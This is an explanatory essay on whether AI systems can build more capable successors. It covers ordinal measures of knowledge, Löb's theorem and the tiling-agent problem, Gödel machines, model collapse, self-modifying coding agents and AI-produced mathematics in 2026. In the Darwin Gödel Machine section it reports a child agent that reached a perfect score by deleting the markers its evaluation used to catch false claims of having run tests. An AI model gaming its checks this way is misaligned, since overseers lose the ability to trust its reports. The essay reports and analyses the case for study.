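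Axioms about consistency also don't change the ordinal score, by Kreisel's result about true statements of arithmetic. To raise the score, a child needs an axiom about notations or well-foundedness. For the theory ACA₀, Pakhomov and Walsh's results imply that repeatedly adding the axiom that the previous theory is reliable about well-foundedness raises the proof-theoretic ordinal from ε₀ to ε₁, ε₂, ε₃ and so on. A line that adds only axioms of this kind stays below ε_ω, however many generations it has, and needs a new idea, or at least a new guess, to go further.

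The risk of acquiring false axioms depends on where the axioms come from. If each of a hundred generations adds a new guess that has a 99% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that the last agent has no false axioms is only about 37%. But if each child adds only the axiom that its parent is right about notations, the risk doesn't accumulate, because if the first agent is truthful, so are all its descendants. An observer who knew the first agent's code and knew that it was truthful would then outrank every agent in the line.

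### Does the parent know the code?

A company that has trained a modern AI system meets this condition because it has the network's file, even though nobody can explain what each of the billions of numbers in the network does. For this step of the proof, the parent only has to paste the child's code into a program that simulates the child. Alexander compares this to functional programming languages such as Haskell, in which programmers combine and rearrange functions without running them. His earlier, formal version requires only a program that lists the notations the child knows, which is less than the full code.

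There are some exceptions. A child that searches the web or calls other companies' programs depends on code that isn't in its file. Two collaborators may keep parts of the code secret from each other, as in the exception Alexander gives. The parent must also know that the file it has is the one that will run.

Random choices in the child's operation make it harder to know that the child is truthful, and are less of an obstacle to knowing its code. Language models usually pick each word at random from a list of candidates, and often give even poor candidates a tiny chance. The parent can still write a program that prints everything the child might list, but the proof requires the parent to know that all of those possible outputs are notations, including the unlikely ones.

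### Does the parent know that the child is truthful?

Opacity matters much more here, because people usually establish that a program makes no false claims by understanding how it works. Today's language models also fail the condition because they sometimes state false mathematics. Nobody can know that they are truthful, so the theorem doesn't apply to them or their creators.

A designer can get round this by adding a proof checker to an unreliable model and discarding every statement that doesn't come with a valid proof from a fixed list of axioms. She doesn't need to understand the model. If she knows that the axioms are true and that the checker works, she knows that the combined system is truthful, and if she also meets the other conditions, she outranks it. The system might prove more theorems in a week than she could in a lifetime. But to outrank her, it would need a new axiom about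 notations, and the filter stops it from adopting any axiom she hasn't approved.

*Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) restates Alfred Tarski's theorem that no formula in the language of arithmetic can pick out exactly the true sentences of that language. A parent limited to its child's language therefore can't in general say "everything my child believes is true" in one sentence. Alexander instead uses a separate statement for each thing the child might believe, such as "if the child knows that 1 + 1 = 2, then 1 + 1 = 2."

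People usually decide whether to trust a program by testing it, but testing gives the parent less assurance than the proof requires. Suppose that each of the child's claims about notations has a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the others. The parent can reasonably rely on any one of them. But the chance that the first 10,000 are all right is about 1 in 22,000, and the child's list never ends. The program that prints the list is a notation only if *every* item on it is one, so the parent should be almost certain that this program is not a notation. The parent therefore can't use the list to get a higher ordinal, even though it is very confident in each claim.

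If the parent is instead 90% sure that the child's whole list of notations contains no mistakes, it should be at least 90% sure that the program printing the list is a notation. The parent then outranks the child only if being 90% sure counts as knowing, in which case a version of the theorem applies again. But an agent that accepts everything it finds 90% likely will eventually accept something false, and the theorem will then no longer apply to it.

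Most human creators rely on individual claims. Engineers who release a chess program or a language model expect it to be mostly right but don't believe it is infallible. The theorem therefore gives little reason to think that their systems must rank below them.

### Parents with limited time

Alexander accepts that his assumption of unlimited deduction makes sense only for idealized agents. But the proof requires the parent to draw only a few short conclusions, which a person could do in minutes.

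The proof does not need unlimited time either. If a parent and child each have one day to name the largest ordinal they can, the parent can submit a program that simulates the child for a day and prints every notation the child lists. If the parent knows that the child is truthful, it knows that this program is itself a notation for an ordinal larger than any the child will name, so the parent wins without running the program.

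This is much like answering every number with "whatever you say, plus one". The parent may not be able to tell which ordinal it has named, or even whether that ordinal is larger than ω², without studying the child's reasoning or running the simulation. So the theorem partly holds when agents have limited time, but only as an advantage for the parent in naming ordinals. The child may still be far better at finding a proof by a deadline.

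### Children that go on learning

A child can come to score higher than the parent that wrote it by learning from an outside source. Suppose a parent scores ω² and writes a child that scores ω·5. If a reliable mathematician then teaches the child a notation for ε₀, the child's score rises to at least ε₀ + 1, while the parent's stays at ω². Telling the parent about the lesson, as Alexander proposed, might let it catch up, but the child would then be compared with a better-informed parent than the one that wrote it.

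Even a full record of the child's observations may not be enough to bring the parent up to date. In one of Alexander's examples, Agent 4 knows that Agent 5 trusts its professor and that the professor told Agent 5 that ε₀ is an ordinal. Agent 4 can work out what Agent 5 will conclude, but needn't draw the same conclusion if it doesn't trust Agent 5. Similarly, the parent has to know that what the mathematician said was true. Knowing that the child was truthful when created doesn't settle whether it will believe only true things later.

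Most of what a child learns from the world, such as the layout of a city or the properties of a new alloy, won't affect its ordinal score. But it could make the child much better than its parent at navigation or engineering, and the theorem doesn't limit that.

### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a closely related result about a machine designed to build a successor. They asked how a machine that acts only on proofs could justify building its equal. They weren't trying to show that the successor must be worse. A program can easily build an equal by copying its own file.

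Suppose agent A takes an action only if a theory T proves that the action is safe. A wants to build agent B, which will follow the same rule. A can't list everything B will do, since B is partly meant to handle situations A hasn't thought about. But A does know that B will act only when T proves that the action is safe. To conclude that B's actions are in fact safe, A also needs the principle that if T proves an action is safe, then it is safe.

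A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 creates a problem here. If T proves the statement "if T proves S, then S", then T already proves S. So T can prove "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe" only when T can prove directly that the action is safe. A would therefore have to settle every one of B's decisions in advance, and would then have little need for B.

Löb's theorem follows quickly from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:

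1. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S".
2. Add the assumption that S is false. The enlarged theory can now prove that T doesn't prove S.
3. If T doesn't prove S, then adding "S is false" to T causes no contradiction. So the enlarged theory proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that. So T contradicts "S is false", which means that T proves S.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. In a comment quoted alongside *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents*, an informal guide to their paper, a reader suggests that A need only verify that B acts on proofs in T and will build only successors that do the same. But this doesn't let A infer "it is safe" from "T proves that it is safe". Another problem, raised in the comments, is that such a rule would stop later agents from ever improving their basic logic.

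If A instead gives B a weaker theory that T can prove reliable, the obstacle disappears for one generation. B must then give its own child a still weaker theory, and so on. Alexander's corollary describes this decline. He takes it as evidence against an intelligence explosion, while Yudkowsky and Herreshoff take it as a sign that the theory of how agents should reason is missing something. Their response seems more appropriate for real machines, because a machine that can't prove its successor reliable may still be able to build a reliable one.

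One way around the obstacle is to require less than truthfulness. Suppose A only needs B never to cause a disaster that a mechanical check would detect. If such a disaster were going to happen, a theory with enough arithmetic to describe the check could prove it by working through the check. If the theory is consistent, it can't also prove that no such disaster will happen. So for goals of this kind, A only has to know that B's theory is consistent, and there are endless chains of theories in which each proves the next consistent. For many other goals, consistency isn't enough. For example, a consistent theory can prove that a machine will eventually finish a job even if it never will.

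In another proposal, by Benya Fallenstein, each agent's trust in its successor depends on a counter that drops by one each generation. The agents reason about the counter without knowing its value, so they can all use the same rules and none has to be visibly weaker than its parent. But the guarantee still lasts only until the counter runs out.

Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the problem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states a version of Löb's theorem, due to Andrew Critch, for proofs of limited length. Suppose a system can prove that, for every sufficiently large k, a certain statement about k is true if it has a proof of length at most k. Then for every sufficiently large k, the statement has a proof of length at most k. A system that adopted "my short proofs are reliable" as a general rule would therefore soon prove falsehoods.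 By the same theorem, if a program cooperates only when it finds a short enough proof that its partner will cooperate, two copies of it will cooperate, provided they can search through long enough proofs.

A more radical way around Löb's theorem is to use agents that reason with probabilities, which the theorem doesn't block. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing this in 2013. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would trust their successors, but Demski and colleagues sketch conditions under which some agents that maximize expected utility would. These agents choose the option whose possible outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by probability.

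*Seeking Collaborators*, Abram Demski's description of the project, calls this tiling. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them will never choose to modify itself or its successor in a way that changes them. The project's agents are updateless, so they choose a complete plan for what to do after every possible observation and judge it by their original beliefs. The central theorem is that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could do at least as well by acting normally as by changing its own future behaviour.

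The theorem assumes that the agent is logically omniscient, meaning it already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. This is a serious limitation because a created agent can't be better at mathematics than a creator that has already worked everything out. So the theorem explains why an ideal reasoner would not modify itself, but not when a limited reasoner should trust a better one.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned follow-up, tries to replace omniscience with learning. Its agent may misjudge what it will later choose. If that misjudgement could leave it worse off by at most ε, then its preference for modifying itself can be no stronger than ε. As the agent learns, its average error shrinks towards zero. But the average can shrink towards zero even if the agent makes a few large errors, and one large error in self-modification could do lasting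 damage.

Demski's current project, as MATS's *Abram Demski* describes it, comes closer to the question of whether to trust a more intelligent successor. It models human progress and AI progress as logical inductors (programs that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time) to study when one should trust the other. A useful answer would have to specify what evidence could justify trusting a reasoner whose conclusions one can't yet check.

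### Proving that a change is useful

A parent might also ask only whether creating a child would be worthwhile, without asking whether the child is truthful. The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* (2003), takes this approach. It starts with an ordinary program for solving problems and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what it knows about its surroundings and how it earns rewards. The proof searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now would bring a higher expected total reward than keeping the current one. When it finds both, the machine switches to the new program.

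The new program can replace any part of the old one, including the proof searcher. The machine switches only if it can prove that switching now is better than keeping the current program and continuing to search, so it doesn't just take the first small improvement it finds.

Proving that an agent is useful doesn't require proving that it is truthful. A navigation program that treats the Earth as a perfect sphere relies on a false assumption, but the distances it calculates are usually correct to within about half a percent. Somebody could prove that the program would save a shipping company fuel without believing that assumption. Truthfulness doesn't guarantee usefulness either, since a program that printed only "0 = 0" would be truthful but useless.

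A Gödel machine could even create a child that scores higher than it does on Alexander's measure. Suppose the machine scores ε₀ and earns rewards only for winning at chess. It finds a new program that provably plays better. The program also contains a true axiom, that E is a notation for ε₀, which its chess-playing part never uses. The machine can prove that switching to the new program is useful without proving the axiom. The child then scores more than ε₀ because of the axiom, which is unrelated to the chess skill that justified creating it.

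The two questions are connected when the child's usefulness depends on conclusions the parent can't check in advance. If the chess program will later rewrite itself whenever it proves that a rewrite would help, the parent has to consider whether those proofs will be reliable. A general argument that they will be faces the Löbian obstacle. The parent might find a more limited argument, for example that nothing the child does later could lose more than the switch gains. But the more freedom the child has to act on its own reasoning, the harder such an argument is to find.

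Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove, and adds that people couldn't do much about such improvements either. His view of people is too pessimistic, because they often adopt changes they have tested but not proved, and many of those changes turn out well.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows how many improvements a machine must miss if it switches programs only when it can prove the new one is better. The paper gives a program a score of 1 if it stops and outputs 1 on a particular input, and 0 otherwise. Proving that a new program improves on an old one sometimes requires proving that the old one will run forever, and no sound method can do this in every case. If a Gödel machine's axioms are true, it will never make a bad switch by this measure, but it will miss infinitely many good ones.

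They also prove that no automatic test can do better in all cases. Suppose a test always finishes, accepts every improvement and rejects everything else. Then somebody could write a program that runs the test on its own code and makes the verdict wrong by outputting 0 if the test accepts it and 1 if the test rejects it. Letting the test toss coins doesn't help, even if it only has to be right two-thirds of the time, because an ordinary program could work through every possible run of tosses and take the majority verdict. The program that defeats the test still exists if the test is kept secret, though secrecy may stop anyone from finding it.

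These are worst-case results, and Moser and colleagues stress that they don't rule out self-improvement or useful tests. A time limit defeats the trick, because a program that has to run the whole test inside itself can't finish before the limit. But such a test measures only what a program does within the limit. One of their constructions works for any even number of tasks. With ten tasks, the agent starts by solving all of them correctly but too slowly to count. Each new version solves one more task in time and loses the ability to solve another at all. After five updates, each of which passed the test, the agent's score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks it can solve with unlimited time has fallen from 10 to 5. An occasional test with a longer limit would have revealed the loss.

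Recent systems named after the Gödel machine, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, rely on tests like these instead of proofs. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, found that the coding agents that scored highest on programming benchmarks were not reliably the ones whose later modifications turned out best. A child's current test performance may therefore be a poor guide to how good its own children will be.

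## What machines that build machines have shown so far

Samuel's checkers program showed in the 1950s that people can build a machine that plays a game better than its maker. Later cases are harder to judge because some of the creators are people and others are machines, and information often comes from outside the chain of creators and creations without anyone keeping track of it.

### AlphaGo Zero

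In 2017 David Silver and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero in *Nature*. The programmers who created it supplied the rules of Go, a neural network with random settings, a search procedure and a training procedure, but no human games or advice on strategy.

For any position, the network estimates how promising each move is and who is likely to win. The search uses these estimates to explore about 1,600 continuations, and usually chooses a better move than the network would alone. The program plays both sides of a game this way. Training then adjusts the network so that its move estimates are closer to the search's choices and its prediction of the winner is closer to the actual result. A better network improves the search, which then produces better moves for training the network.

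After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It ran on 4 specialised chips and its opponent on 48, so it didn't win by having more computing power. Nobody knew how to play that well, so the programmers could not have told it how.

A program of this kind can still have a serious weakness. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against KataGo, an open-source program with a similar design. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs can beat the attacker. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones that KataGo then fails to defend. One member of the team, a strong amateur, learned this method and beat such programs without a computer's help. The one-step claim is true for Go if agents are judged by their results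 against ordinary opponents, but this is less clear if they are judged by their results against whoever is best at exploiting them.

### Mathematics in 2026

Alexander's measure concerns mathematical knowledge, so results in mathematics are more relevant to his theorem than results in Go. Machines were still working on school competition problems in 2022, when OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* described a program that had solved two problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

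In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, settling a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 AI agents found the proof under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The search took about 88 hours, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

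A month later OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The best known concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of 1/2. The new proof establishes the weaker result that none has a real part above 7/8. Previously, mathematicians could exclude only a narrowing sliver near the line where the real part is 1.

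*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the full solutions cover roughly 6% of them. But according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company published only the results it judged significant, so the model may have solved some easier problems too. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the failures as well.

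The model's speed advantage over its creators is, on its own, a poor explanation for its mathematical results, at least for those that hold up. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this to between 1 and 20 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Twenty million tokens is around 15 million words, which a person thinking at 200 words a minute would get through in about 1,250 hours, less than a year of full-time work. Yet many people had failed for decades to solve some of the problems.

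### How far people have checked the proofs

Less than a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction reused in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Such errors can spread because the manuscripts depend on one another. For instance, a 62-page proof about which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results from the same release that nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

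The most reliable check uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. About 42% of the main results come with a complete Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field and found seven of them relevant and only one verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

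Writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than writing it for people. An OpenAI model settled Paul Erdős's geometry question about equal distances between points with an 18-page proof. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that a later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because it needed a deep theorem that nobody had yet written in Lean.

Even a complete Lean proof shows only that the statement in the code is true. Someone still has to check that it is the statement people care about. This is fairly easy for the zeta result, because the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the function. For the Navier–Stokes proof, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper, so Lean hasn't checked that argument. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s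 approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

In October OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which describes some of the basic forces of nature, exists as a mathematical object. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and a committee of physicists later released its Lean code. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematician Peter Woit argues that the code establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official statement of the prize problem explicitly excludes. If he is right, the proof could be free of errors and still not prove what OpenAI claimed.

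### What the model drew on

OpenAI's staff created the model in these cases, but it learned much of what it knows from other people's mathematical writing, which the staff had mostly never read. Scientific American reports that two of the most exciting results from an earlier OpenAI model, Astra, used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

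It is also hard to tell how much people helped. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every October manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland's reply that people should treat this as unverified until they can use the model themselves. OpenAI didn't use its standard procedure for the zeta proof, and people edited the write-up, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

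These results support the one-step claim in an everyday sense, since the model found proofs that its makers had not. They don't show that people can create such a model without outside information. A model that had never seen human mathematics would have had to rediscover centuries of it first.

### Why new theorems do not settle the ordinal ranking

Theorems are at least the right type of evidence for a measure of intelligence based on knowledge. A machine that can prove something its makers didn't know might seem to have higher ordinal intelligence than they do.

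But Alexander credits an agent with everything that follows from what it knows. OpenAI's mathematicians presumably accept the axioms behind a Lean proof, so idealized versions of them, with unlimited time, would prove the same theorem. Oddly, a more thorough check therefore weakens the case that the machine outranks its makers, because a complete Lean proof shows that the theorem already followed from axioms people accept.

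The zeta result wouldn't raise anyone's ordinal score even if it were added as a new axiom. If the function had a zero with real part greater than 7/8, a long enough calculation would find and confirm it. The claim that no such zero exists therefore has the same form as Goldbach's conjecture, and Kreisel's result applies to it too.

Results about ordinals themselves wouldn't settle the ranking either, because a truthful agent's record puts a lower limit on its score but no upper limit. Suppose a truthful model lists a notation for ε₀, so its score is at least ε₀ + 1. To show that its makers rank lower, someone would have to establish that the makers would never list a notation for ε₀ or anything larger, however long they thought. No finite record of their work can establish this, since the next notation they list might be larger than all the others.

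The model also made false claims, so it isn't a truthful agent and has no ordinal score. A combined system that published only claims Lean had verified could have a score, but like the filtered system discussed earlier, it would rank below any designer who met the theorem's conditions.

Real agents can miss what follows from their own results. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, citing New Scientist, reports that outside researchers noticed in December that a published OpenAI proof also solves a harder problem about computer circuits than the one the model was working on. An idealized agent would have known this as soon as it had the proof. Much of the work of mathematics is noticing such consequences, which Alexander's measure does not count.

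### Models that learn from their own output

Model collapse is the best-known case of models producing worse successors. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2024, after experiments with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a replacement for the whole training set, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated this. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

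Average performance declined less than this suggests. Shumailov and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one. Training on the real articles cut perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations lost some of that gain but still did better than a model with no such training.

Rare material is the most likely to be lost. Suppose one article in a thousand is about church architecture, and a model generates 1,000 articles for its child. The chance that none of them is about church architecture is about 37%. If that happens, the child gets no examples, and its own child probably won't either. Small losses like this add up, much as uncorrected errors made the simulated robot arms fail. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the introspection threshold, describe model collapse as a loss of information that would affect even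 a model that understood itself perfectly.

However, when Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original data in each generation instead of discarding it all, the models got only slightly worse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) worked out the effect of keeping all the old data in a simple model, linear regression. The error after n generations is n times that of the first if each generation's data replaces the last, but it never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times that of the first if new data is added to the old.

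Zhang and colleagues cite a more pessimistic finding by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, that even a tiny fraction of generated data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. The two results are compatible because a model's error can stay below a fixed limit for any number of generations even if adding more data doesn't reduce it.

A test that rejects bad output can do more than slow the decline. Yunzhen Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) proved that, in a simple setting, even an imperfect verifier can prevent collapse, and supported this with experiments on matrix calculations and news summaries. OpenAI's 2022 olympiad program used Lean as its verifier. Each new proof that Lean accepted became training data for the next version, which could then prove harder statements. People supplied the statements and the checker, and the program found the new proofs itself.

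Without such a check, models often fail to correct themselves. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Jie Huang and colleagues in which language models often made their answers worse when they revised them without outside feedback. Zhang and colleagues also report that Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own output, stops improving after a few rounds. These results come from older models, and a model that recognises errors better should get further before it stalls.

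### Students that outperform their teachers

A model trained by a weaker model can surpass it. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on correct answers, had them label new examples, and then trained large models on those labels, mistakes included. With the best method, a model from the GPT-4 family trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on a set of language tasks. The large models improved much less on the small ones at predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

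This works partly because random mistakes cancel out. Suppose a teacher gives the right label 80% of the time, with independent errors, and the student recognises that 25 of the examples share the same answer. The majority label will be right more than 99.9% of the time. But if the teacher makes the same mistake on all 25, the student will learn it.

Edwin Zhang and colleagues (2024) found something similar when they trained a chess model only on games by players rated up to 1,000. At its best settings, the model played at about 1,500. It learned to make the moves those players would make on average, which left out many of their individual blunders. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 didn't surpass them, apparently because their games were less varied.

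The teacher contributed very little in the OpenAI experiment. The large student had already learned from a huge amount of human writing, and the teacher's labels mainly indicated which of its existing abilities to use. OpenAI built the student, so it would be misleading to call the teacher its parent. The experiment does show that a supervisor's accuracy doesn't limit the accuracy of what it supervises. But a line of machines that depended on this effect would need a more capable student at every generation, and the teacher doesn't provide one.

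### Programs that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, comes much closer to a line of machines that create one another. Each agent consists of a language model and a body of Python code that lets the model read files, edit them and run programs. The system works as follows:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few children.
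2. The parent studies a record of its failures on programming tasks and proposes a change to its own code.
3. It makes the change, which creates a child.
4. The system tests the child on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The first agent solved 20% of a set of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50%. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents' changes to themselves included better editing tools and a way to generate several solutions and choose between them. Many of these changes also helped when the designers switched to a different language model.

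The language model never changed, so the gains came from making better use of it. Such gains are likely to shrink as the obvious improvements run out. People wrote the benchmarks and the rules for choosing parents, and no agent could alter them. The best agent has fewer than 80 generations of ancestors because the archive branches.

In a separate experiment, the designers asked the system to stop agents from claiming to have run tests they hadn't run. One child achieved a perfect score by removing the markers that the evaluation used to detect such claims. The designers caught this because they could read the code. The case illustrates why Alexander's conditions are hard to meet in practice. The parent had its child's complete code and a perfect test score, but the score was misleading.

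The Self-Taught Optimizer, an earlier system by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, is a short program that asks a language model for improvements to any piece of code and keeps the best one. The researchers had it improve its own code. Its average performance rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 as the language model but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5. This resembles von Neumann's threshold, although a few rounds with a handful of models can't show whether the change is sharp or gradual.

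Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine mostly change how the system evaluates its agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses the performance of an agent's descendants to estimate how promising the agent is. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues describe in their survey, lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents but keeps them fixed between changes. Evolving the evaluators could prevent the agents from running out of things to learn from a fixed test. It also makes progress harder to measure, since scores from earlier and later evaluators may not be comparable.

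### AI's part in building its successors

The companies that develop language models also use them to build the next ones. One of the clearer measurements of how much this helps comes from AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It uses the company's Gemini models to propose changes to a program and an automatic test to select the best ones. DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had sped up one important calculation in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%.

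Gemini therefore helped build its own successor, along with the engineers who set the problem and wrote the test. The saving is small. If every generation cut training time by a further 1%, halving it would take 69 generations, and each would need a new saving. Shorter training doesn't make the model more intelligent unless the developers use the time they save to train it further.

Companies' reports of how much AI helps their staff are harder to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues gauged the strength of the feedback using Anthropic engineers' own estimate that AI makes them about four times as productive. In a controlled experiment in early 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software they knew well, and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

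Models have improved a great deal since then, so the experiment can't show how much today's models help, but it shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether a tool speeds them up. Output is easier to count, but writing more code doesn't necessarily produce a better model.

These cases also do not fit Alexander's exception for collaborators who keep code secret from each other, because an AI company can read everything its staff and models write.

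### Has any closed line kept improving?

AlphaGo Zero is the strongest candidate for a machine that built a better machine, if each version of its network counts as the child of the one before. Every 1,000 training steps, the program tested the latest network against the best so far in 400 games. The new network replaced the old one only if it won more than 55% of them. The three-day run produced about 700 networks to test. After each test, the best network generated the games that trained the next ones. The training used no human games.

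The training games could come from several recent networks, so this isn't quite a single-parent line, but all of those networks descended from the same random start. The line also fits the limit on the complexity of closed lines. The final network contained millions of numbers and got all of its strategy from calculation, but in principle one could describe it by giving the training program, the starting point of the random-number generator and the number of steps.

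But a training program wrote every part of each new network, and no network in the line could change that program. The networks became more skilled at Go, which helped their successors get better only at Go. They also played only against networks in the same line, which may be why programs of this kind don't discover how to defend the ring of stones.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to a closed line than it appears. The benchmark tasks and their answers would fit in a file, and if the first agent had started with that file, the scores would have risen just the same with nothing more from outside. Shumailov's language models also formed a closed line, but they got worse. The main difference is that the Darwin Gödel Machine used a test to separate better agents from worse ones, whereas each of Shumailov's models was trained on whatever text the previous model produced.

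Unlike skill at Go, programming skill also helps an agent write the next agent. But the experiment measured how well later agents solved programming tasks, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine results suggest that this is an unreliable guide to how well they improve themselves. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own capacity to improve. To challenge that conclusion, researchers could give early and late agents from the same line the same starting program and computing time, and see which produce better successors.
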